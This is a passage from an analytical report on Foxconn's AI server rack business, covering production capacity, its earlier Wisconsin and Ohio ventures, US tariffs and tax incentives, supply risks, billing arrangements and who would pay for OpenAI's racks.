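An earlier report, Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026), published in March, gives the same number, 2,000 racks a week, as the expected 2026 capacity of Foxconn's American production hub alone. Both statements could be true only if nearly all of Foxconn's racks came from the United States, or if its total were well above 2,000. More likely, the March article gave a company-wide target, or a planned maximum, as the capacity of one site.

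If each rack draws 130 kW and cooling and other overheads add 20%, one gigawatt supports about 6,400 racks, close to the earlier estimate of 6,300. The larger allowance for overheads lowers the estimate for Vera Rubin racks from about 3,900 to 3,700.

At 1,000 racks a week, one gigawatt takes Foxconn more than six weeks. At 2,000 a week it takes a little over three.

| Amount of computing | Racks | Time at 1,000 a week | Time at 2,000 a week |
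|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 GW of 130 kW racks | 6,400 | 6.4 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| 1 GW of 227 kW racks | 3,700 | 3.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 GW of 130 kW racks | 64,000 | 64 weeks | 32 weeks |

The 10 GW in the last row equals the American capacity OpenAI had under contract by April 2026. Building the racks for it would occupy every Foxconn line for more than seven months, even at the doubled rate. Altman's aim of one gigawatt a week would require more than three times that rate, even if Foxconn supplied no other customer.

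Foxconn may also build fewer racks than its capacity allows. KGI, a Taiwanese broker, estimated in July 2026 that all manufacturers together shipped about 25,000 of Nvidia's large GPU racks in 2025 and would ship 60,000 to 70,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure is an average of 1,150 to 1,350 a week. If Foxconn built half of them, it would average about 600 a week, well below 2,000.

The gap could have ordinary explanations. Foxconn also works for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so its count may include racks with other chips. A factory can reach a high weekly rate in December after a slow start to the year. It can also have enough workers and floor space for 2,000 racks but receive GPUs for only half of them. Chiang expected Foxconn's shipments to more than double in 2026, which fits KGI's forecast for the industry, so the growth is more certain than the weekly maximum.

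### The Wisconsin display factory

Foxconn's earlier American plans are a good reason to judge the company by its output rather than its promises. In July 2017, at the White House, it announced a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin to make large liquid-crystal screens, the kind used in televisions. Its contract with the state set a target of 13,000 jobs and offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits. President Trump attended the groundbreaking in June 2018.

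Foxconn soon replaced the planned factory for large displays with a smaller type of factory, then considered other products. The state paid the credits only for results, and its agency counted 281 qualifying employees at the end of 2019, against a minimum of 520 for that year. In 2020 the state refused Foxconn's claim, partly because the company was not building the factory described in the contract.

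The two sides signed a much smaller contract in April 2021.

| Agreement with Wisconsin | Investment | Jobs | Main product |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2017 contract | $10 billion | 13,000 | Large displays |
| 2021 contract | $672 million | 1,454 | Foxconn's choice |
| 2025 expansion | $569 million | 1,374 | Data centre hardware |

The 2021 contract kept about 7% of the promised investment and 11% of the jobs, let Foxconn decide what to make, and reduced the maximum credits to $80 million. Foxconn built several large buildings, including a factory of about one million square feet and a glass globe intended for a data centre, but it never began producing displays on the planned scale. Microsoft later bought much of the surrounding land for an AI data centre campus.

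Performance-based credits protected the state from most of the loss, but gave less protection to local governments, which had already spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes. Families had also sold their homes to make room for the factory. Culpium, which is generally favourable to Foxconn's American plans, calls the Wisconsin project "disastrous".

The buildings proved useful when demand for AI servers took off, because Foxconn already had finished factory space with a strong power supply and could add production there much faster than on an empty field. This was more luck than planning, since the 2017 plans were for a display factory.

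### The Lordstown car plant

In Ohio, Foxconn relied on a customer that failed, Lordstown Motors. General Motors had stopped making cars at its Lordstown plant in 2019 and sold the plant to Lordstown Motors, a new company that wanted to build electric pickup trucks. Foxconn bought the plant for $230 million in a deal that closed in May 2022, and agreed to build the trucks under contract.

Lordstown Motors had little money and sold very few trucks. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2023 and sued Foxconn, accusing it of breaking a promise to invest more. Foxconn denied this. The plant had far more space than its work required, and a contract to build cars for another start-up, Fisker, fell through when Fisker also went bankrupt.

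Foxconn sold the property and its machinery for about $375 million, according to its stock exchange filings of August 2025. The buyer was a little-known company called Crescent Dune, and press reports soon identified SoftBank as the investor behind it. Foxconn had paid $230 million, but the difference isn't all profit because it also spent money on the plant before selling it.

### Why the server factories are different

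Foxconn has customers for its server factories, whereas it planned the Wisconsin display factory before it had firm buyers, in an industry where prices were falling. At Lordstown it had a buyer, but the buyer did not have enough money. In Houston it makes servers for Nvidia and Apple, two of the richest companies in the world, and Liu says customers have booked its AI server capacity for at least a year and a half.

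The product also suits American costs better. An Nvidia AI server can sell for up to $5 million, as much as 4,000 to 5,000 iPhones, according to Culpium. Wages make up a small share of that price, and robots can handle large parts in standard positions more easily than the tiny parts in a phone. But the Wisconsin factory would also have been highly automated, so automation alone does not make an American factory succeed.

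Foxconn now expands in smaller steps, buying existing buildings and filling them before adding more, so a fall in demand would leave it with fewer half-finished projects. It expects to have slightly more than 10,000 employees in the United States at the end of 2026, fewer than it once promised for Wisconsin alone.

The main risk is a slowdown across the AI industry. Bookings cover 18 months, which is short compared with the life of a factory. If demand fell, Foxconn could use some of the buildings for other electronics, but the heavy power supplies and liquid-cooled test halls would lose much of their value.

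OpenAI's agreement looks more like Foxconn's earlier plans for a display factory in Wisconsin and a truck plant in Ohio than like its Houston factories, because it names no plant and is not backed by an order. But Foxconn does not need an order from OpenAI to keep its factories busy. It can try out a jointly designed rack on production lines that other customers already pay for, which it could not do with either of those plans.

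## Tariffs and incentives for building in the United States

In late 2026, American tariffs gave Foxconn little direct reason to assemble AI racks in the United States. Servers for large American data centres could probably enter duty-free, while an American rack factory would pay duty on some of the parts it imported. Shorter deliveries and the threat of wider tariffs were better reasons to build there.

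### The duties in force

A tariff, or duty, is a tax that the importer pays on the value of goods when they enter the country. Servers and chips have long been free of the normal US duty, so any duty on an imported rack comes from tariffs the government has added separately.

The broadest of these tariffs took effect on 24 July 2026 and covers 60 economies. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) imposed it under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. USTR (2026) said it did so because these economies do not keep out goods made with forced labour. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (2026) lists the rates.

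The US also has a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and on products that contain them, whichever country they come from. President Trump imposed it on national security grounds in January 2026.

| | Taiwan | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty since July 2026 | 10%, including the normal duty | 10%, or zero if the goods enter free under the North American trade agreement | 12.5%, on top of the normal duty and older China tariffs |
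| Chip tariff on racks for large US data centres | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Further duty proposed in November 2026 | Up to 15% in total, with servers exempt | No finding yet | Up to 20% for most goods, on top of older China tariffs |

The July duty adds to the tariffs that the US has charged on many Chinese goods since 2018, according to Mohawk Global's *US Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on 60 Economies* (2026). A Chinese part that already carried a 25% tariff now carries at least 37.5%. AI servers for the American market come mainly from Mexico and Taiwan, so the combined tariffs affect parts such as cables and fans more than whole racks.

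Several exemptions matter for AI racks:

- Products for US data centres do not pay the chip tariff. The exemption covers only sites above 100 megawatts, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), but OpenAI's large campuses easily meet that limit.
- Chips for American research, repairs, start-ups and public bodies are also exempt from the chip tariff, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* sets out. This could cover a prototype rack that OpenAI tests in a laboratory.
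- USTR exempted some products from the July duty because taxing them could disrupt the whole economy, or because American buyers cannot get enough of them elsewhere. The tariff code of each product decides whether it qualifies.
- Goods that fall under the national security tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper pay those instead of the July duty, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026). This can apply to heavy electrical equipment, which contains a lot of metal.

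Servers were probably exempt from the July duty. Earlier general tariffs had mostly excluded them, and in October 2026 CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, still described a tariff on servers as a future threat.

The 25% chip tariff is also narrow. The government's fact sheet describes it as covering Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. Both chips are older than the accelerators in Foxconn's current racks. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the tariff applies only to chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. Newer chips may therefore be too fast to fall under it.

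The tariff seems to have been aimed mainly at chips bound for other countries. One day before the announcement, the government had made it easier to export H200s to China, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thought the tariff was a condition of those sales. The tariff hardly affected American data centres. In the first half of 2026, companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units while paying almost none of the tariff, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

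### How the rules changed after November 2025

When OpenAI and Foxconn announced their agreement, most of the general tariffs rested on a 1977 law about economic emergencies. In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed to cap the general rate on Taiwanese goods at 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. A month later, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs.

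The government replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10% tariff under another law, which limited it to 150 days. The temporary tariff expired on 24 July, and the forced labour duty began the same day, as NAM's *Trump Imposes Sweeping Tariffs Under Section 301* reports. Taiwan got the lower rate partly because it had promised in its trade agreement with the United States to ban imports made with forced labour.

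On 25 November 2026, USTR ruled against 14 economies again, this time for having too much manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) explains that USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account when setting the proposed ceilings. Taiwan's total would therefore rise from 10% to 15%, not to 25%. Total duties on some Chinese goods could exceed 40%, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and none of the proposed duties is in force.

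The rules for Mexico depend on the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which was due for a joint review in July 2026. All three countries can agree to extend it to 2042. Otherwise it lasts until 2036, with a review every year. Any of them can leave with six months' notice. The treaty could therefore end well before a rack factory built in Mexico wears out.

The general tariff on Taiwanese goods has had three legal bases in just over a year, and USTR has proposed a fourth action. Planning and building a factory takes longer than that, so Foxconn cannot sensibly choose a site based on the current rate.

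### The duty on one rack

The following example uses a rack worth $4 million, the estimated price of a GB300 rack. Manufacturers don't publish a full breakdown of the price, so the split is an assumption:

- Boards, chips, memory and network equipment cost $3.5 million.
- Power supplies, batteries, fans and cooling equipment cost $200,000.
- Assembly, testing, overheads and profit come to $300,000.

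The last figure includes about $241,000 of gross profit, at the 6.02% margin used earlier, and leaves $59,000 for wages and other direct factory costs. If a Texas factory imports all its parts, 92.5% of the rack's value comes from abroad.

The table shows the duty under different rules if the parts come from Taiwan and power and cooling equipment gets no exemption.

| Rules | Whole rack from Taiwan | Whole rack from Mexico | Assembled in Texas |
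|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July duty, with servers and boards exempt | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| July duty, without that exemption | $400,000 | $0 under USMCA, otherwise $400,000 | $370,000 |
| Proposed 15% duty on Taiwan | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Proposed fallback of 25% on Taiwan | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 25% chip tariff on all servers and boards, plus the July duty on other parts | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $895,000 |

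Under the rules that probably applied in late 2026, assembling in Texas saves no duty and may add some. The proposed duty on Taiwan would increase this disadvantage. According to the Taiwanese news report *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), the exemptions cover complete servers, circuit boards, switches and chips, but cover power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers only for use in civil aircraft. An importer would therefore pay 15% on a power supply shipped separately to Houston, even though the same part would enter duty-free inside a finished rack.

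Even when servers do pay a duty, American assembly saves less than one might expect. If the rack and its parts pay the same rate, the factory avoids duty only on the value it adds itself:

saving = rate × value added in the United States

A 10% tariff on $300,000 is $30,000, or 0.75% of the rack's price. If building the rack in Texas costs over $30,000 more, the tariff does not cover the difference.

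The zero tariff shown for Mexico in the table applies only if a rack meets the trade agreement's rules of origin. Customs officers may still treat a rack as Taiwanese if workers in Mexico only assemble it from finished Taiwanese boards.

Foxconn's subsidiary Q-Edge asked to manufacture in a foreign-trade zone in Houston. Factories in these zones can often pay the duty rate for the finished product instead of the rate for its parts. But for the July duty, U.S. Customs and Border Protection requires importers to fix the status of each part when it enters the zone. Q-Edge could therefore delay paying the duty on an imported power supply, but could not avoid it by building the power supply into a duty-free server.

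The proposed duty gives Foxconn a reason to make power and cooling equipment in the United States, which is one of the three efforts in its agreement with OpenAI. If Foxconn made all $200,000 worth of this equipment for each rack there, it would save $30,000 per rack, or about $190 million for a gigawatt of GB300 racks. Its American factories would still have to buy steel, aluminium and copper, so higher metal prices could offset part of the saving.

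### If the chip tariff widens

The last row of the table shows the largest tariff risk. The January order required the Commerce Department to report on data centre chips by 1 July, which could lead to changes in the tariff. Stan found that the department had not published the report by late August, and CCIA wrote that the exemption was still under review in October.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that a broad chip tariff was coming but that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. It is unclear whether Foxconn would benefit. The January order linked any broader tariff to credits for investment in making semiconductors, according to JD Supra's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry*, and Foxconn's factories assemble racks using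 chips made by other companies.

CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building data centres, which implies that this equipment makes up about 62% of the cost. It also estimates that the tariff would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. CCIA's members would pay the tariff, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The 15.6% figure is more reliable than the $900 billion figure because it depends mainly on what companies buy rather than on how they would react to the tariff.

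CCIA also disputes that a large increase in the number of servers from Mexico is behind the growing trade deficit. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while the average price rose three and a half times. These figures are consistent with a shift from ordinary servers to far more expensive AI systems, but they do not show that production is moving from Mexico to Texas.

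A tariff at this level would give a Texas factory an advantage of only about $105,000 on a $4 million rack, because most of the duty would fall on boards that the factory would also have to import. To gain much more, Foxconn would have to use American-made chips or qualify for an exemption. American factories therefore help Foxconn more in bargaining than in avoiding the duty.

### Tax credits and state subsidies

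The main federal incentive in this field is the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created in 2022 for factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. It lets a company subtract part of the cost of the building and its machines from its tax bill. Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% in 2025. The 2022 law requires construction to begin by the end of 2026. The credit does not cover factories that put finished chips into racks.

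OpenAI asked the government to change this on 27 October 2025, 24 days before it announced the Foxconn agreement. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed extending the credit to:

- AI server production
- AI data centres
- The supply chain for making chips
- Grid components such as transformers, and the special steel they need

The credit would give a server factory useful but limited help. If all of Foxconn's planned $569 million expansion in Wisconsin qualified, the 35% credit would be worth about $199 million. For a one-gigawatt data centre it would be worth $17.5 billion, based on Liu's figure of $50 billion a week for a gigawatt a week. That money would go to the data centre's owner, who could claim it even for racks from Taiwan unless Congress added a condition. Extending the credit to data centres, as requested, would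 therefore help the companies that lease data centres to OpenAI much more than it would help American factories.

Lehane also asked for grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, partly to cut the wait for transformers, switchgear and cables "from years to months". The evidence supports this request better, because long waits for transformers are a proven problem, while Foxconn already has customers willing to pay for its servers.

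States also offer subsidies, and Wisconsin has become more careful with them. Its 2017 contract for the display factory offered Foxconn up to about $219,000 per planned job, while its 2021 replacement offered up to about $55,000.

Many states also exempt large data centres from sales tax on their equipment. In Texas, where the state rate is 6.25%, this saves $250,000 on a $4 million rack, several times what American assembly would save under a 10% tariff. The exemption attracts data centres, but because it applies wherever a rack is made, it gives buyers no reason to choose American-made ones.

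### OpenAI's search for American manufacturers

In January 2026, OpenAI invited American manufacturers to propose factories for its data centres, consumer devices and robots. Its *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) gives a ten-year horizon for moving "significant portions" of this manufacturing to the United States. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) pointed out that the request does not say how much OpenAI plans to spend.

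The data centre list contains only power and cooling equipment, including generators, transformers, chillers, coolant distribution units and cold plates. It leaves out racks, servers and network switches, although OpenAI's public announcement mentioned computing equipment. OpenAI may have considered racks covered by its work with Foxconn and others. The overlap in power and cooling suggests that OpenAI did not want to depend on Foxconn alone for that equipment.

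Manufacturers had to compare their costs with those of factories abroad, list the government incentives available and explain how they would limit the effect of tariffs. OpenAI evidently expects American production to cost more in some cases and wants to know who will cover the difference.

First proposals were due in June 2026, and OpenAI plans to choose suppliers in March 2027 and start joint planning in April, though it may start some partnerships earlier. As with the Foxconn agreement, OpenAI asked manufacturers to do work and share plans before it had promised to buy anything.

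### Does American assembly make supply more secure?

OpenAI justified the agreement partly on grounds of resilience, and American assembly does remove some risks. It shortens delivery and avoids sudden changes in the duty on finished racks. When the July duty began, customs exempted goods in transit only if they had been loaded onto a ship before 24 July and cleared customs before 28 July. Ships from Taiwan usually take at least two weeks, so a cargo that left in mid-July could arrive too late for the exemption. Imported parts carry the same risk, but a factory with a few weeks of stock has time to adjust.

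The argument against this is that the most important parts still come from Asia. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. It began producing some of them in Arizona in 2025, but they still had to be packaged with their memory in Taiwan. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. If these supplies stopped, the Texas factories would soon have to stop production.

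A second assembly site can only partly reduce the risk of supply interruptions. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of a serious interruption to chips, 2% to memory and 2% to rack assembly, all independent. The chance of at least one is about 6.8%. A second assembly site with the same 2% risk lowers it to about 5.0%, but adding more sites cannot bring it below 4.9%, because they all need the same chips and memory. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, since a war or a large earthquake in Taiwan could stop chip production and local assembly together.

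Foxconn or its customers could keep more parts in stock, but this is expensive. At $3.5 million of electronics per rack, building 1,000 racks a week uses $3.5 billion of parts. A four-week reserve would tie up $14 billion and cost $700 million a year at 5% interest, and the chips would lose value whenever Nvidia released a new generation.

The imported share of 92.5% is higher than the share of the money that goes abroad, because a large part of the price of Nvidia's boards is Nvidia's profit. But supply still depends on physical parts, and a rack can't work without memory.

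American production adds more supply security for the equipment around the racks, because a factory that makes manifolds, coolant distribution units or cables can buy much of its material in North America and does not need the newest chips. But Lehane warned that a few foreign suppliers dominate the supply of copper, aluminium, electrical steel and rare earths, and asked the government to build a reserve of critical raw materials.

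## Who pays for the racks and what Foxconn earns

Foxconn's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$3.02 trillion, about $91 billion, but profit attributable to shareholders was NT$77.5 billion, or $2.35 billion. Most of the difference went to the suppliers of chips and other parts. The arrangement for buying those chips affects Foxconn's margins, how much cash it needs and how much it could lose if a customer fails to pay.

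### Why the gross margin fell while profit rose

Foxconn's revenue rose 46% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales* (2026). Its cloud and networking division, which includes AI servers, brought in 54% of that revenue. A year earlier, Focus Taiwan had put the division's share at 42%.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
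|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | NT$2.06 trillion | NT$3.02 trillion |
| Share from cloud and networking | 42% | 54% |
| Gross margin | 6.35% | 6.02% |
| Operating expenses as a share of revenue | 2.92% | 2.19% |
| Operating margin | 3.43% | 3.83% |
| Net margin | 2.80% | 2.57% |

The operating margin is gross profit minus the cost of management, sales and research. The net margin is what remains for shareholders after tax and other items.

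Foxconn's chief financial officer, David Huang, blamed the lower gross margin on the product mix and the rising cost of key components. Both can reduce Foxconn's margin without reducing its profit in dollars. Suppose Foxconn earns $100,000 on a rack that sells for $3.5 million, a margin of 2.9%. If memory becomes $200,000 more expensive and Foxconn passes on the increase without a markup, it still earns $100,000, but the price rises to $3.7 million and the margin falls to 2.7%.

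Operating expenses grew much more slowly than sales. Based on the margins, they rose about 10%, from about NT$60 billion to NT$66 billion. As a share of revenue, they fell by 0.73 percentage points, more than the 0.33-point fall in gross margin. Huang credited economies of scale and, according to the Taiwanese business report *鴻海Q3營益暴增64%首破千億！雲端占比正式超車消費電子，劉揚偉點名ASIC、CPO成新成長引擎* (郭, 2026), automation. Operating profit rose 64% to NT$115.4 billion.

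Shareholders' profit rose by only 34%, and 黃 (2026), in *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修*, calculates that the net margin fell by 0.23 percentage points. According to Hon Hai's *FY 2026Q3 has been approved by the BOD*, Foxconn earned NT$288 billion before tax in the first nine months of 2026, of which about NT$70 billion went to tax and about NT$30 billion belonged to outside investors in its subsidiaries.

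Foxconn can earn more on each rack by making more of its parts. 郭 reported that Liu said in November 2026 that the company could make over half of the components itself, compared with about 40% a year earlier. He was probably counting parts rather than measuring their value, because the chips that Foxconn has to buy account for most of the price.

### Investment and the forecast for 2027

In November 2025, Liu said Foxconn would invest $2 billion to $3 billion a year in AI for the next three to five years. This was more than half of its annual capital spending of roughly $5 billion, according to The Standard's *Foxconn to spend up to US$3 billion a year on AI*.

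LatestLY reported in May 2026 that Foxconn planned to raise capital spending by 30%, from about $5.6 billion to about $7.3 billion. In August the company was still aiming for growth of more than 30%, according to Tu. If AI still accounts for more than half of capital spending, Foxconn is spending at least $3.6 billion a year on it, more than Liu first announced.

Foxconn also planned to spend up to NT$42 billion (about $1.3 billion) on its own AI computing clusters between December 2025 and December 2026, according to Quartr's *Hon Hai Precision Industry (2317) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. It therefore uses AI racks as well as making them, so it can find some early faults without waiting for a customer to report them.

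Foxconn predicts "high double digit growth" in AI rack shipments in 2027, according to *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (Lee, Lee and Blanchard, 2026). The company does not give numerical forecasts. It expects shipments to more than double in 2026, so percentage growth would slow in 2027, but the increase in racks shipped could be just as large. For example, if shipments rose from 100 to 200 in 2026, 50% growth in 2027 would add another 100.

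Foxconn's revenue may grow faster than its rack shipments because new racks cost more. A Taiwanese broker expects revenue to reach NT$15.5 trillion in 2027, partly because the price of the newest racks has jumped, according to SETN's *單季稅後淨利775億元！鴻海Q3獲利超預期 投顧喊買新目標價曝* (2026). Rack shipments show how busy the factories are better than revenue does, and operating profit better shows what Foxconn gains from the work.

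Foxconn's shipments of servers with ASICs, chips designed for a narrow range of work, rose by about 150% in a year, while its shipments of GPU servers rose by about 70%. This trend is especially relevant to OpenAI because its Jalapeño chip is an ASIC. 郭 writes that ASIC servers need more custom boards, power equipment and cooling than GPU servers do. This gives Foxconn more engineering to charge for and more reason to value an early look at OpenAI's plans.

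### Buying the chips or borrowing them

A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn can bill for a rack in two ways. Under buy-and-sell, Foxconn buys the chips, builds them into the rack and charges the customer for everything. Under consignment, the customer buys the chips and has them delivered to the factory. Foxconn never owns them and charges only for its work and the other parts.

The table compares the two for the same rack. It uses assumed figures of $3 million for chips, $500,000 for everything else and $100,000 for profit, because no published contract gives these prices. The factory builds 1,000 racks a week and holds the parts for four weeks.

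| | Buy-and-sell | Consignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foxconn's revenue per rack | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Foxconn's profit per rack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 2.9% | 20% |
| Value of four weeks' stock | $14 billion | $2 billion |
| Interest on the stock at 5% a year | $700 million | $100 million |
| Interest per rack | $13,500 | $1,900 |

Foxconn does the same work and earns the same profit before interest in both cases, but its margin is seven times as high under consignment. A change in billing alone can therefore make the company look more profitable or smaller. In practice, the profit would probably differ a little, because a manufacturer that buys and stores expensive chips will try to charge for doing so.

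DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that Foxconn had told investors that consignment helps its gross margin, that buy-and-sell usually hurts it, and that the choice depends on the customer. Foxconn and OpenAI have not said which method they would use for a jointly designed rack.

Other manufacturers face the same problem. The gross margin of Quanta, a Taiwanese competitor, fell from 8.58% in the second quarter of 2024 to 6.85% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Borecraft's blog post *AI server ODMs are running into awkward math*. In April 2026, Wiwynn, another Taiwanese server maker, adopted a compromise in which it buys memory for some customers as their agent and leaves the cost out of its own revenue.

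The way Foxconn bills customers also makes it harder to work out how many racks it sells. Cloud and networking revenue came to about $49 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that came from racks at $3.5 million each, Foxconn would have sold only about 14,100, or fewer than 1,100 a week. The company says it can build about twice as many. It may have spare capacity or sell many racks for less. Some customers may also supply their own chips, so that their racks add little to revenue.

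### The cost of holding stock

Under buy-and-sell, the $14 billion of stock in the example is more than half of the NT$865 billion (about $26 billion) in cash that Foxconn had at the end of September 2025, according to Quartr. Foxconn also has to wait for customers to pay, though it can delay paying its own suppliers:

cash tied up = weekly cost × (weeks in stock + weeks until the customer pays − weeks until Foxconn pays suppliers)

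If parts spend four weeks in the factory, the customer pays eight weeks after delivery and Foxconn pays its suppliers after six weeks, Foxconn's money is tied up for six weeks. At $3.5 billion a week, that amounts to $21 billion, or $3 billion if the chips are consigned. A customer that pays a month earlier can therefore be more valuable to Foxconn than one that offers a slightly higher price.

Chips can also lose value while Foxconn holds them. If $3 million of chips fell in price by just over 3%, the loss would equal Foxconn's whole profit on the rack. Suppliers sometimes compensate manufacturers for price cuts, and in late 2026 a shortage was pushing memory prices up, so holding stock could be profitable for a time. The risk is greatest when demand falls suddenly, because Foxconn would then own expensive parts for racks that customers no longer want.

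Consignment moves this risk to the customer, who must pay for the chips before the rack is built. Microsoft could do this easily. A young company with large commitments would find it harder, and might prefer buy-and-sell because the manufacturer would then finance the chips for a few weeks.

### Who would sign the purchase order

Because OpenAI rents most of its computing, the buyer of the racks could be another company that charges OpenAI for their use.

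| Possible buyer | Where the money comes from | Main risk for Foxconn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its revenue, investors and loans | OpenAI runs short of money before it pays |
| A cloud company, such as Oracle | Its own funds and loans, repaid from OpenAI's rent | It cuts its order if OpenAI rents less |
| The owner of the data centre | Loans secured on a long lease | It may provide only the building and power |
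| A financing vehicle | Loans secured on the racks and the rent | It has no other business to fall back on |

A financing vehicle is a company that investors set up to own one group of assets. It would borrow money, buy the racks from Foxconn and lease them to OpenAI, then use the rent to repay its lenders. If OpenAI stopped paying, the lenders could take the racks and lease them to someone else. The racks lose value quickly, so lenders usually want their money back within a few years.

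Foxconn has good reason to care which of them signs. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a buyer fails to pay for a $3.5 million rack, and that Foxconn would recover half the price by selling the rack elsewhere. Its average loss is:

0.02 × $3.5 million × 0.5 = $35,000

This is more than a third of the $100,000 profit in the example. At a 5.7% chance of default, the expected loss would equal the profit. If the customer had supplied the chips, Foxconn would have only $500,000 at stake, and the expected loss at a 2% chance of default would be $5,000.

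A manufacturer can protect itself by asking for a deposit or bank guarantee, or by delivering in small batches and stopping if a payment is late. A cloud company with other customers is a safer buyer than a new company that depends on OpenAI alone. An order through Oracle, an existing customer, would also be the easiest to arrange.

### The Ohio lease

OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio shows how many companies can stand between OpenAI and the maker of its racks. SB Energy, the landlord, is building the campus on the site of a former uranium processing plant. It also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to Deutscher. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity in 2028 and construction to run through 2032.

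The reported terms do not identify the buyer of the racks. A 20-year lease will outlast several generations of them, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said OpenAI's systems there could be "upgraded repeatedly with each new generation". This makes it practical for the racks and the buildings to have different owners. SB Energy could own the site and the power supply, while OpenAI's affiliate, a cloud company or a financing vehicle buys the racks and replaces them when they become outdated.

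Nvidia's support made the lease possible on these terms, but press reports differed widely on the size of that support. Two weeks before the announcement, *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia might provide $250 billion of backing. Nvidia's filing later capped its guarantee of lease and power payments at $105 billion.

The Wall Street Journal, which Deutscher cites, described the $105 billion as protecting the site's value. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy could not find another tenant, Nvidia would cover the shortfall when SB Energy sold the site. Nvidia's filing is the better guide to the legal terms, but in both accounts the money protects the landlord and its lenders and would not pay Foxconn for racks.

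Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, so it will supply the chips, guarantee some of the rent and own part of the landlord. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia could lose sales, owe money under its guarantee and see its investment fall in value, all at about the same time. Foxconn, which depends on Nvidia for much of its server business, would then face both a weaker OpenAI and a weaker Nvidia.

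Even the first phase in Ohio would have only a modest effect on Foxconn's results. At Vera Rubin's density, 800 megawatts would support about 3,100 racks, which would cost $11 billion at the assumed price of $3.5 million each. If Foxconn built them all and earned $100,000 on each, its profit would be $310 million, less than a tenth of its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate is very rough because the racks available in 2028 will probably be denser and more expensive.

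### Can OpenAI pay?

Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the Ohio plan as completing OpenAI's "pivot from building to renting compute". Renting spreads the cost over many years and lets OpenAI use equipment it could not afford to buy at once. But it does not make the equipment cheaper, because the rent has to cover the owner's interest and profit as well as the racks.

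The Ohio guarantee is some evidence that OpenAI's own promise to pay was not enough. A landlord with a financially strong tenant does not normally ask the tenant's chip supplier to guarantee the rent. Lenders would also have noticed that OpenAI is making large commitments to several companies at once, all of which depend on the same future revenue.

A more favourable explanation for Nvidia's guarantee is that few companies could support a project of this size alone. In return, the campus will use almost only Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia may have offered the guarantee partly to keep out AMD and OpenAI's own chip. The guarantee shows that investors wanted more security for a very large project, not that OpenAI is likely to miss its payments.

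A buyer's ability to pay in the first few months after delivery matters far more to Foxconn than its finances over the next 20 years, because a manufacturer needs to be paid only once for each rack. SB Energy, by contrast, needs OpenAI to pay rent until the 2040s. Foxconn could safely sell racks to a buyer whose long-term finances are doubtful, provided the buyer pays on delivery. Its longer-term risk is that OpenAI's difficulties would reduce total rack orders.

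### What happens if AI spending falls

Foxconn depends on cloud companies' spending. "Their capital expenditure is our market," Liu said in May 2026, according to The Star's *Foxconn has immense confidence in growth momentum due to AI, chairman says* (2026). He put that spending at $700 billion for the year and thought it could reach $1 trillion in 2027. He also expects cloud and networking to bring in more than 60% of Foxconn's revenue within three to five years, which would make the company more dependent on that spending.

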